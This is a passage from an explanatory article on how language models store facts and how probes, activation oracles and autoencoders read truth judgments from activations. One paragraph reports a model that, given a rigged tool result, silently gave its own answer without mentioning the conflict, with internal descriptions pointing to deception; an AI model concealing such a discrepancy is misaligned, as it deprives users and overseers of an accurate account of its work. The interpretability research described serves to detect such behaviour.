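Third, the last token uses the relation to extract the right item from the subject's activations. This happens in higher layers, where blocking the last token's access to the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Attention does most of the extraction. In 68% of the prompts given to GPT-2 XL, the attention output of at least one layer scored the model's final answer above every other word.

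The third step, extraction, has to select the right answer from many candidates. Just before it, the right answer ranked on average about 1,000th among the words that the subject's activations promoted. A program that inspected the activations for "Vovin" after the first step would find many associations, and the name of his academy might be far down the list. The program would also have to supply the relation, and it would then be repeating much of the model's own computation.

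Geva and colleagues also found facts in attention heads, which ROME doesn't edit. In 30% of GPT-2 XL's successful extractions, and 39% of GPT-J's, the weights of some attention head linked the subject directly to the answer. In GPT-2 XL these links were spread over 150 heads. Facts therefore have at least two kinds of storage outside the middle layers, the attention heads and the early feedforward parts.

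The researchers studied only correct answers, so the three steps may not describe what happens when a model gets a fact wrong or has never encountered it.

### Editing works where tracing finds nothing

If causal tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, that layer should be the best one to edit. Meng and colleagues compared tracing results with editing success only on average over many facts, and Hase and colleagues later compared them for each fact.

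They selected 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they traced the feedforward parts, restoring five neighboring layers at a time, and then used ROME to edit the fact separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. They scored each edit by dividing the increase in the false answer's probability by the largest possible increase. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.91, for example, would score 0.9, because the increase is 0.81 out of a possible 0.90.

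Hase and colleagues traced many facts in GPT-J to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, layers 4 to 9. The tracing effect peaked at layers 1 to 3 for some facts and at layers 16 to 20 for others, but editing still worked for them. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

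Writing a new fact into a model may be a different task from finding one already stored there. To allow for this, they tried four variants of the editing task that are closer to what tracing measures. In their example, the standard edit makes the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden.

| Task | Prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard edit | Normal | Make "Sweden" more likely |
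| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noise hides the subject | Make "Spain" more likely |

They combined these tasks with four editing methods. Tracing results never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. The results helped most with fact forcing, which copies the conditions of causal tracing and has little practical use. They were nearly useless even for erasing a fact, where knowing its location ought to help.

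One weakness of the ROME result is that success rates varied little. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so the choice of layer may predict success so well mainly because the last layer is a bad choice. But the link to tracing stayed weak when they measured success on paraphrases or similar subjects, and when they used another model and another dataset.

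They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Since each layer adds to the activations, a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. On this view, causal tracing finds where the activations carry information about a fact, while editing finds where an intervention can change the answer. A successful edit therefore doesn't confirm the tracing results, though they may still be sound.

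Training experiments point to yet another region, the late layers. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model new facts by training small sets of added weights. Adding them at all layers worked best, with 90% accuracy on direct and paraphrased questions. When they restricted the additions to a quarter of the layers, late layers did best and early layers did poorly. This shows where training can easily add a fact, but existing facts may well be stored somewhere else.

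### Neurons that change with the question

In 2022, Dai and colleagues made a more ambitious claim about location, that a fact such as Canada's capital depends on as few as two to five "knowledge neurons", usually in the top layers. A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers that a feedforward part computes between its two matrices. The team found these neurons by measuring how strongly each neuron's value influences the probability of the right answer.

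Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, an older Google model, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't plural but often comes before plural nouns. The neuron therefore seems to track which words tend to occur together.

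The effect was also weak. Suppressing such neurons changed the model's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases. In another group's tests on facts, edits based on knowledge neurons succeeded between 2% and 48% of the time. Niu and colleagues conclude that feedforward parts store patterns of word use, which they don't consider knowledge. Their results show that a few neurons can shift the probabilities, but the rest of the model still determines the answer.

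In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether different wordings of the same fact lead to the same neurons. They identified the neurons for each wording, then calculated the share of all those neurons that appeared for more than one wording. If one wording leads to neurons A, B and C and another to C, D and E, only C is shared, so the score is 1/5, or 0.2.

In an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, 77% of facts fell below the threshold for consistency with all three search methods. Their consistency scores averaged about 0.03. Even the facts above the threshold averaged less than 0.2, so hardly any fact had a stable set of neurons.

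Erasing the neurons gives more convincing evidence, because a search method that returned random neurons would produce low scores too. When Chen and colleagues set the weights for one wording's neurons to zero, the effect carried over to other wordings with a score of 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones. Erasing the neurons for every wording raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Chen and colleagues infer that neurons are tied to particular questions more than to facts, and that attention selects the neurons used to answer a given question. But the erasures were far from complete even for the original wording, with scores around 0.3, so these neurons can't be the only place the facts are stored.

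### Edits that do not spread

Changing a fact should also change whatever follows from it. If somebody learned that Canada had moved its capital to Rome, they would stop calling Ottawa the capital.

Niu and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". The edited model still called Ottawa the capital when a prompt began with "Ottawa". In another example, they replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person to see about a toothache, and the model then recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME edits a fact in only one direction, so a full change would need a second edit starting from the other name.

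Editing methods also often fail to update facts that an edit implies. If an edit changes a man's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also change the city where he studied from Dublin to Boston. Niu and colleagues cite a test in which editing methods scored about 50% on inferences of this kind and about 90% on simple paraphrases.

An edited model can also revert to the old fact. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. They edited a Llama 3 model to name Donald Trump as president instead of Joe Biden, and it did so when asked directly. When they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the prompt, it went back to Biden. On one test set, models edited with ROME gave the old answer in 38% to 62% of cases, depending on the kind of text that came before the prompt, and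 models edited with AlphaEdit did so in 35% to 73%. The researchers built the test set from facts that had already reverted at least once, so these rates are not typical.

Xie and colleagues traced part of the reversal to attention heads in late layers. In the Llama model edited with ROME, switching off the heads that contributed most to the old answer reduced its probability from 57% to 36%. They take this as evidence that those heads hold the original knowledge, which would fit what Geva and colleagues found in attention weights. But the inserted text mentions Biden, so the heads may partly be copying a name from the prompt.

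Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried an even simpler test in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* They edited models to say that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux was English. Then they gave the models the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". After the edit, "English" should be a wrong ending.

With MEMIT and a Llama 3 model, the new answer appeared after "is" for 98% of the facts on one dataset and after "is not" for 69%. Training the edit on the negated sentence made little difference. After edits such as one saying that a person's language is *not* English, the model still gave the negated answer ("English") to the ordinary prompt 82% of the time. The edit seems to tie a name to a word largely regardless of the words between them. On a different dataset, the new answer followed "is not" only 6% of the time, so the failure isn't universal. A model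 that handled negation badly before any editing would also show some of this pattern.

These failures might come from the editing methods, so they don't prove that the original facts are equally fragmented. Training on thousands of documents could connect the pieces of a fact in ways that changing one matrix doesn't. But the failures do show that controlling the answer to one question is weak evidence of having found where the model stores the fact.

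### Storage, recall and verdict

"Location" can mean three things here. Storage refers to the weights that, if changed, would change the model's answers. Recall is the route that information takes through the activations to an answer. A verdict would be a pattern in the activations, after the model has processed a whole claim, that differs between claims it treats as true and claims it treats as false.

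Looking up a claim in a model's stored facts would require each fact to be stored in a consistent place, and the evidence suggests that facts aren't stored that way. Early and middle feedforward layers and attention heads all contribute, and their shares vary with the fact and its wording. A program could in principle add up these contributions in the right proportions for a particular claim, but running the model on the claim already does that.

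Distributed storage also makes it hard to prove that a fact is absent. A matrix such as **W** returns a value for every key, even the key for a linguist who never existed, so a missing fact doesn't leave an empty slot. Failing to find a fact at one site isn't strong evidence either, because it may be stored at another. Similarly, Xie and colleagues found that late attention heads could still recover information that models had been trained to forget. Inspecting the weights therefore couldn't settle whether Vovin's 0.48 means that the model has nothing stored about his memberships.

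Even if each fact were stored in one place, reading that place might not show what the model judges to be true. In another experiment, Liu, Xu and colleagues asked edited models whether the new statement was true or false. A 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to the original prompt for 93% of the facts, but judged the matching statement correctly for only 37%. All nine editing methods left a large gap like this on that dataset. A lookup at the edited place would have found "English" for Danielle Darrieux, but the model would more often than not have rejected such a statement if asked.

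This result is less decisive than it looks, because the 2,000 edits may have damaged the models in general and because the researchers asked for the judgment in words. A truth probe reading the activations might match either answer. Still, producing a fact and judging it true gave different results here, and checking a finished claim depends on the judgment.

Even if facts are stored across many weights, it may still be possible to read a model's judgment of whether a claim is true from its activations. The model could compute that judgment from many scattered weights and still represent it compactly once it has processed the claim, much as a pocket calculator can display 204 as the product of 12 and 17 without having that answer stored in advance.

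The mathematics of a simple probe fits this well. Since the activations **h** are a sum of what all the layers have added, the probe's weighted total, **w**·**h**, splits up in the same way after layer L:

**w**·**h**(L) = **w**·**h**(0) + Σ (**w**·**a**(l) + **w**·**m**(l)), summed over layers 1 to L

Any attention or feedforward part can raise or lower the total. Most of the change might come from layer 5 for one claim and from layer 18 for another. The probe uses only the total, so it can be applied without knowing where the model stored the fact.

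Causal tracing supports probing activations to check a claim more than it supports looking up a stored fact, because it measures activations. Restoring the activations at a single token can repair almost half of the damage from hiding the subject. The layers where activations matter most differ between facts, so a probe that reads one fixed layer may do better on some facts than others. This is one reason to read several layers.

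These findings don't establish that models judge whether a claim is true. Causal tracing and the three steps of recall concern how a model supplies a missing word, but in a finished claim the word is already there. By the time the model reaches "American Academy" in the claim about Vovin, it may have activated a different academy, and the information needed to compare the two would then be available at later tokens. But at the end of the sentence the model only has to predict what comes next, and it may be able to do that without comparing them. A mismatch alone wouldn't show that the claim is false, since a scholar can belong to several academies.

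### When the verdict depends on the wording

If two wordings of a claim use different neurons, the model might treat one as true and the other as false. The probe's output would then reflect the wording rather than the model's information on Vovin.

The findings on neurons don't show this directly. Chen and colleagues describe two questions that activate different neurons but both lead to the answer "Beijing". Different contributions can also add up to the same total in a probe. Low overlap between neurons doesn't settle whether they do, so researchers have to test the probe's scores.

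Some variation surely remains, and scoring several wordings of each claim makes it visible. Averaging the scores helps less than one might hope, because the wordings share a subject and a model and so tend to share errors. If the error for a single wording has variance σ², and the errors for any two wordings have correlation r, the average over n wordings has an error variance of

σ² (r + (1 − r)/n)

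With r = 0.5, four wordings reduce the typical error by about 21%, and no number of wordings can reduce it by more than about 29%. If the model has learned the wrong academy, rewording won't reveal the mistake.

The spread of the scores can be more useful than their average. Suppose four wordings of the Vovin claim scored 0.44, 0.47, 0.48 and 0.52, and four wordings of another claim scored 0.10, 0.48, 0.49 and 0.85. Both sets average about 0.48. The first suggests that the model represents the claim as neither clearly true nor clearly false under any of the wordings, while in the second the result depends on the wording.

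The objection is correct for claims of the second kind, which pass in one wording and fail in another. They don't meet the standard of consistency that Ren and colleagues set for a belief, so the sensible result is "no settled verdict", even if a claim's average falls clearly on one side of the cut-off.

Context raises the same problem. The edited models that went back to Biden had the same weights each time, and only the preceding text differed. A biography that has already mentioned the American Academy might likewise make a model more likely to accept Vovin's fellowship than if it processed the claim alone. Probing the claim without its context avoids that influence, but the result may not match how the model treated the claim while writing the biography.

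## How a probe reads truth from activations

A probe measures the activations for a claim along a particular direction, whether the model processes the claim alone or with its context. Researchers find that direction using statements they already know to be true or false.

### Making a probe

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Researchers collect labeled statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true), with about as many false ones as true ones.
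2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer and one token. Most use the last token, often the period, because attention can bring information there from the whole statement.
3. They fit the classifier described earlier, written here as p = σ(**w**·**h** + b), where σ is the logistic function.
4. They repeat this at several layers and keep the layer that works best on statements set aside for the purpose.
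5. They test the probe on statements that played no part in the earlier steps, ideally on a topic that the training statements didn't cover.

The best layer to probe is usually past the middle of the model, but its exact depth varies. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) found it between 56% and 70% of the way through five models. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) reports a median depth of 68% for the smallest of three Qwen3 models and 89% for the largest.

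The last step most often exposes a bad probe. Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly, using trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions. When they trained and tested the Qwen3 probes on the same set of questions, eight of nine had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.82. For Gemma 3, they trained on two sets and tested on the third, and the AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.57. The three sets differ in format as well as topic, so this is a harsher test than training on cities and testing on chemical elements.

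### An example with three activations

Suppose a model had only three activations per token, and four statements produced these invented values:

| Statement | Activations **h** | **w**·**h** + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. (true) | (2, 1, 0) | 4.5 | 0.99 |
| Lima is in Peru. (true) | (1, 3, 2) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Paris is in Peru. (false) | (0, 1, 2) | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Lima is in France. (false) | (−1, 3, 2) | −3.5 | 0.03 |

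Each city and each country appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, so no single word predicts the label.

The simplest way to find **w** is to subtract the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones. The averages are (1.5, 2, 1) and (−0.5, 2, 2), so **w** = (2, 0, −1). Setting b to 0.5 makes p = 0.5 at the point halfway between the averages. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these values of **w** and b.

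A new claim with activations (0.2, 4, 1) gets a total of 0.4 + 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.1, which gives a probability of 0.475. Its second activation is higher than any in the training statements but has no effect, because that activation had the same average for true and false statements.

Logistic regression finds **w** by gradual correction instead. It penalizes each true statement by −ln p and each false one by −ln(1 − p), then adjusts the coefficients to reduce the total penalty. For a true statement, one adjustment is

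**w** ← **w** + η(1 − p)**h**

where η sets the size of the step, and b changes by η(1 − p). Starting from the values above, with η = 0.1, one step on "Lima is in Peru" raises its probability from 0.62 to 0.74. It also changes **w** to about (2.04, 0.11, −0.92). The second coefficient is no longer zero, only because this statement happened to have a large second activation.

Further steps may correct that, but the problem is much larger in a real model. With 4,096 coefficients and a few hundred statements, many settings of the coefficients can separate the training statements perfectly, and some of them rely on incidental wording. Researchers therefore usually also penalize large coefficients and test the probe on new topics.

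### Early methods and what they missed

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, review the work that led to current probes. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations that was a small neural network, not a plain logistic regression. With a single intermediate step, such a classifier has the form

p = σ(**u**·f(**Wh** + **c**) + b)

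where f is a simple nonlinear function. It can draw a curved boundary between true and false statements, whereas a linear probe can draw only a flat one. The extra flexibility didn't solve the harder problem. Levinstein and Herrmann later found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements.

Marks and Tegmark used a difference of averages like the one in the example:

**w** = **μ**(true) − **μ**(false)

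Their directions also worked on new topics and sentence structures, which was good evidence that something close to truth lies along a straight line in activation space. But they studied only factual statements, at selected layers.

This method needs few examples. Armstrong and colleagues used a version that subtracts the average activations for a question's wrong answers from those for its right answer. With 50 examples, its accuracy at choosing answers was within 2.1 percentage points of that of logistic regression trained on the same examples. It detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model gave to the answer's words.

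Their experiments also show that the direction's accuracy depends heavily on which activations researchers subtract. When they subtracted the activations for a question with no answer, the resulting direction was several times more consistent across examples, but in three small models it picked the right answer to science questions only 26% to 35% of the time. Choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability did better, at 35% to 44%, and subtracting the wrong answers did best, at 45% to 67%. The more consistent direction mostly detected that some answer was present, so a strong, stable signal in the activations may have little to do with truth.

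Burns and colleagues proposed a method in 2023 that needs no labels. It uses a statement and its negation, such as "Lima is in Peru" and "Lima is not in Peru". If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives them, training minimizes the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term rules out the easy solution of giving every statement a probability of 0.5. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, a pair scored 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and a pair scored 0.9 and 0.9 has a loss of 1.45. The final score for a statement averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

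Training a probe without labels keeps it from learning a fact-checker's mistakes, but the formula doesn't single out truth. Swapping the two probabilities in every pair leaves the loss unchanged, so something else has to determine which end of the direction means "true". Other properties also reverse under negation, including popular opinion, since people who believe a myth reject its negation. A probe that tracked popular opinion would therefore satisfy the formula just as well as one that tracked the truth.

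### How the layer changes the direction

Poulis and colleagues tested how much a truth direction depends on the layer, the prompt and the difficulty of the statement. They trained linear probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights. Each of their nine tasks had 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true, and they kept 30% of the statements for testing. The figures below are for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, which has 32 layers.

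| Task | Example | Variation along the truth direction, layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 17.0% |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | 13.6% |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | 29.3% |
| Count among two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 3.3% |
| Count among five cities | Exactly 2 of these five are in Germany. | 1.1% |
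| Two counts among six cities | Exactly 2 of these six are in Germany and 1 in Greece. | 1.1% |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

The last column gives the share of the activations' total variation that lies along the probe's direction. A small share doesn't by itself mean the probe fails. Probes for the two-city count reached an AUROC of about 1.0.

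Probes were nearly perfect on single facts from layer 4 onward. But when Poulis and colleagues applied the same probes to negated facts, the AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was about 0, meaning the probes ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. Testing only on single facts would have missed this failure, which disappeared in the middle layers.

Earlier work by Bürger and colleagues helps explain the reversal. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activations that depends on truth is then roughly

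τ**t**(G) + τs**t**(P)

where **t**(G) is a general truth direction and **t**(P) is one whose meaning flips under negation. In plain statements s is always +1, so a probe trained only on those can't distinguish the two and picks up both. Suppose that **t**(G) contributes 1 to its total and **t**(P) contributes 2. A true plain statement gets 3, but a true negated statement gets 1 − 2 = −1, and a false negated one gets +1.

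An early probe may detect only whether a city and a country belong together. "Paris" and "Australia" don't, so "Paris is in Australia" is false and "Paris is not in Australia" is true.

At layer 7, the flipping direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more than the flipping one. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction pattern is a temporary stage in the model's processing. Probes used to check claims should therefore be trained and tested on negated statements as well, and should avoid early layers even if they score well there.

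Truth directions for arithmetic and for counting more than two cities emerged in later layers than those for simple facts. Using one fixed layer for every claim is therefore a compromise when an answer mixes different kinds of claims.

### Asking the model to judge

In another experiment, Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. This changed the probe's direction a great deal. For simple facts, the directions learned with and without the question were almost at right angles, but different wordings of the question led to similar directions. A probe trained on bare statements therefore can't safely be used on the same claims when they come with a question.

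The question also helped some probes work on other tasks. Without it, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic at layer 25 had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simple factual tasks, and a probe trained on two-step arithmetic did much worse. With the question, the two probes averaged 1.0 and 0.96. But the question lowered the best score for some tasks, and in the Gemma models it helped different combinations.

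In control experiments, replacing the colon after "Answer" with a period made little difference. Removing the word "Answer" brought the direction back close to the one for bare statements, so the opening question wasn't enough by itself. The word "Answer" wasn't enough by itself either. When the researchers replaced the question with a nonsense sentence, "Green table running bright", the direction still shifted somewhat, but the probes worked no better on other tasks than before.

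This fits the earlier concern that a model may never evaluate whether a claim is true when the claim appears on its own. After a question and "Answer:", the natural next word is a verdict, so the activations there are more likely to contain one. The drawback is that the probe then reads something closer to the model's upcoming reply, when the reason for reading activations was partly to avoid relying on its output.

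### Claims that take several steps

Difficulty had the largest effect. Probes trained on five-city counts reached an AUROC of about 0.82 on similar statements. In further tests, AUROC dropped from nearly 1.0 once the list had three cities, and fell little more at four or five. With two cities, the model can check that both are in the country without counting.

Probes trained on an easier version of a task did poorly on the harder version. A probe trained on two-city counts had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city counts, although the 0.82 shows that the activations contained more information. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic scored below 0.65 on three-step arithmetic. Even a probe trained and tested on three-step arithmetic reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct.

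These failures may occur because the model doesn't work out the truth, or because it represents the truth in a way that a linear probe at the last token misses. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so their results don't show which explanation is right. The harder statements also tend to be longer, and larger models might do better.

Most atomic claims resemble the easy tasks. For example, the claim that Vovin joined the Academia Europaea in 2015 requires only recall. But the claim that he was in his fifties at the time requires subtracting his birth year from 2015, so a low score would be weaker evidence that the claim is false. Claims with totals, durations or rankings probably require either testing the probe on them separately or having the extractor state the underlying dates and figures instead.

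### Turning activations into words

A probe's score of 0.48 indicates doubt about a claim but not the reason for it. Several newer methods translate activations into words, which might show what else the model represents about the claim.

The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of single words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start by measuring how a small change in the activations at layer l would change the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 texts to get one matrix per layer:

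**J**(l) = average of ∂**h**(final, t′) / ∂**h**(l, t), for t′ ≥ t

The lens multiplies a token's activations by **J**(l), then applies the model's usual last step for choosing a word, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. High-scoring words are those that the activations tend to make the model say, now or later. In one test, a model copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2 silently. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". An older method, the logit lens, omits **J**(l) and works less well in earlier layers.

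The lens can also provide a score, which for a single word such as "false" is **v**·**h** up to rescaling. The score is therefore a linear probe whose coefficients come from the model itself rather than from labeled claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, measured how strongly words like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" surfaced in the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The score was high when the original model was given a false fact in its prompt. After the model was trained on 10,000 documents that presupposed the false fact, the score was as low as for true facts. The lens would therefore fail to flag a mistake that the model had learned in training, and an ordinary probe would probably fail in the same way.

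A high score for "false" is stronger evidence that the model represents a claim as false than a low score is that it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues had a model predict the next word of a past-tense passage. The prediction fit the tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the lens output. It did appear when they asked the model when the events took place. A model might likewise treat a claim as false without "false" appearing, unless something prompts it to judge the claim. The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to write, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

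Activation oracles answer questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, take a copy of the model and train it to accept another run's activations as part of its prompt. The prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this statement true?" After the second layer, each placeholder's activations **h** become

**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ **v** / ‖**v**‖

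where **v** is the list of activations to interpret and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. The oracle then writes a reply. Its roughly one million training examples include Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements, so on questions of truth it is partly another trained probe.

An oracle could also answer follow-up questions, such as which academy the model associates with Vovin. In a similar test, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the tastes and origins of invented people, took activations from a prompt that contained only a name, and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favorite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 about 35%, compared with about 5% for untrained open models. Oracles aren't trained to express doubt, and they often guess.

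Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found two ways to get more reliable answers. On one yes-or-no task, an oracle was right only half the time because it tended to reply "No" to everything. Yet the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83, so a check should use that difference instead of the reply. For open questions, they sampled ten replies and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. On a task of finding a secret word, this raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of cases got an answer.

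They also warn that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that text. An oracle that recovered the sentence about Vovin could judge it from its own weights, which would be much like asking the model directly. On a set of specialized tasks, oracles with extra training never beat simple linear probes.

Natural language autoencoders write a description without being asked anything. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One turns a list of activations into a few short passages of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone. Training reduces the squared error

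‖**h** − rebuilt **h**‖²

so a description earns its reward by containing information that helps to rebuild **h**. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to do a sum using a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. At the token where it gave this answer, the descriptions referred to deception and to something being incorrect, and other methods confirmed that the model had already worked out 491. A truth probe might have given the answer a middling score without showing the conflict between the two numbers.

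The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text on Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Training didn't reduce the rate of such errors. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and so were statements that recurred at neighboring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and using other methods to confirm what they suggest. They also point out that linear probes have less capacity to produce false details.

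Compute is another reason to score every claim with a probe and use the slower methods only on claims near the cut-off. Once the model has processed a claim, a linear probe needs about 4,000 multiplications, while an autoencoder generates around 500 tokens for the activations of a single token. For the claim about Vovin, if an oracle repeatedly named the Academia Europaea, that would suggest the model had confused two academies, and a fact-checker would know what to look up.

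## Scoring claims after the answer is written

A linear probe takes so little compute that it can score every claim in a long answer. The system that gave the Vovin claim a score of 0.4838 scores claims this way, and it needs only one answer from the writer model.

### From a biography to colored text

Han and colleagues divide the check into five steps.

1. The writer model answers the request, in their experiments with at most 512 tokens.
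2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracts the atomic claims, rewrites them to stand alone, and records which stretch of the answer each one comes from.
3. A reader model processes each claim by itself, and the program keeps the activations at the claim's last token. The reader can be the writer model or a smaller one.
4. The probe converts those activations into a probability that the claim is true.
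5. The program colors the matching stretch of the answer on a scale from red to green.

Stretches of text can't overlap, so a word that belongs to two claims goes to whichever claim comes first. In the Vovin biography, a prize and the year he won it are separate stretches. A user who saw only "2009" in red would have to work out what the doubtful claim was.

To train the probe, Han and colleagues run the same steps on prompts from LongFact, a collection that covers many topics, and a checker with web search labels each claim as supported or not. The training sets are small, with 25 to 75 topics per model and between about 1,500 and 4,500 claims. The basic probe is a logistic regression that minimizes

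average loss + λ Σ |wⱼ|

where the loss is the usual penalty for wrong probabilities. The second term charges for the size of every coefficient, which pushes most of them to zero. A more flexible classifier, XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, did only slightly better.

The choice of token mattered far more. With the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, the AUROC on held-out LongFact claims was 0.55 at the first token, 0.77 at the second-to-last and 0.80 at the last. At the first token, the model has processed little more than the beginning of a name. GPT-4o-mini writes every claim in the same format, so the last token is nearly always a punctuation mark. Han and colleagues think this uniformity is one reason such a simple probe works.

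### From LongFact topics to biographies

For the main test, Han and colleagues had each model write biographies of 30 people from FActScore, then scored the resulting claims (about 1,600 to 2,100 per model) with the probe trained on LongFact. For the 8-billion-weight model, the change from LongFact's topics to biographies lowered the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.75.

Transfer was worse in the reverse direction. A probe trained on biographies scored 0.86 on other biographical claims but only 0.71 on LongFact. Perhaps the probe learns shortcuts from biographies, such as relying on how famous the subject is, that help less with claims on other topics.

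Larger models gave slightly better results. When each model read its own claims, the AUROC rose from 0.726 with 3 billion weights to 0.758 with 405 billion, or about 0.015 for every tenfold increase in size. The margin of error on each AUROC is about 0.01. Given one true and one false claim, even the best of these probes scores the false one as more likely to be true about a quarter of the time.

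Han and colleagues describe the scores as well calibrated for most models because the remaining claims become more accurate as they discard those with the lowest scores. For the smallest model, only a third of whose claims were true, accuracy rose only after they had discarded more than 70% of the claims. But this test checks only whether the scores rank claims correctly. Halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged but ruin the calibration, and comparing Vovin's 0.48 with a fixed tolerance requires calibrated scores.

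### What the probe saves

The alternatives in the comparison require the writer model to generate more text. They assume that claims the model makes up will vary more from one output to the next than claims based on what it has learned.

- Semantic entropy turns each claim into questions, has the writer answer them several times, and measures how much the answers differ in meaning.
- P(True) collects several answers to such questions, shows them to the model, and asks whether the original claim is true.
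- SelfCheckGPT, in the version tested here, asks the writer to judge each claim in the context of its own text.
- Graph methods have the writer answer the original request several more times, extract the claims from every answer, and link each claim to the answers that support it. A claim scores well if it sits near the center of the resulting network.
- A combined method adds the writer's stated confidence in a claim to the share of its answers that support it.

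The probe beat the first three and roughly matched the last two. On the 405-billion-parameter model, it used about a hundredth of the computation that a graph method needs with ten extra answers. A graph method's computation can grow in proportion to k(k + 1) for k extra answers, because each one adds new claims and another text to compare claims with. At that rate, going from five extra answers to ten raises the computation from 30 units to 110.

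A hundredfold saving on scoring doesn't make the whole check a hundred times cheaper. All these methods need the extraction step, which Han and colleagues call a computational bottleneck. Sampling can also be simpler than the graph methods. The best all-round method that Bouchard and colleagues tested just averages, over m extra answers, the probability that each answer implies the claim:

score = (1/m) Σ P(answer j implies the claim)

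This method was the best or within 0.01 of the best in all ten combinations of writing model and dataset, and using more than five extra answers barely helped. Results depended on the subject. On biographies by newer models such as Gemini 2.5, the best methods did at least as well as Han and colleagues' probes, but on questions about science and geography they reached only 0.67 to 0.72.

A ranking of this quality is still useful. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. But this filtering also removes many true claims. If 72 of 100 claims are true, keeping 50 at 90% accuracy leaves 45 true claims and discards the other 27.

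### INTRA: several tokens and several layers

Han and colleagues read one token at one layer, while Vazhentsev and colleagues combine many tokens and layers in a method called INTRA (Intrinsic Truthfulness Assessment), which has three equations.

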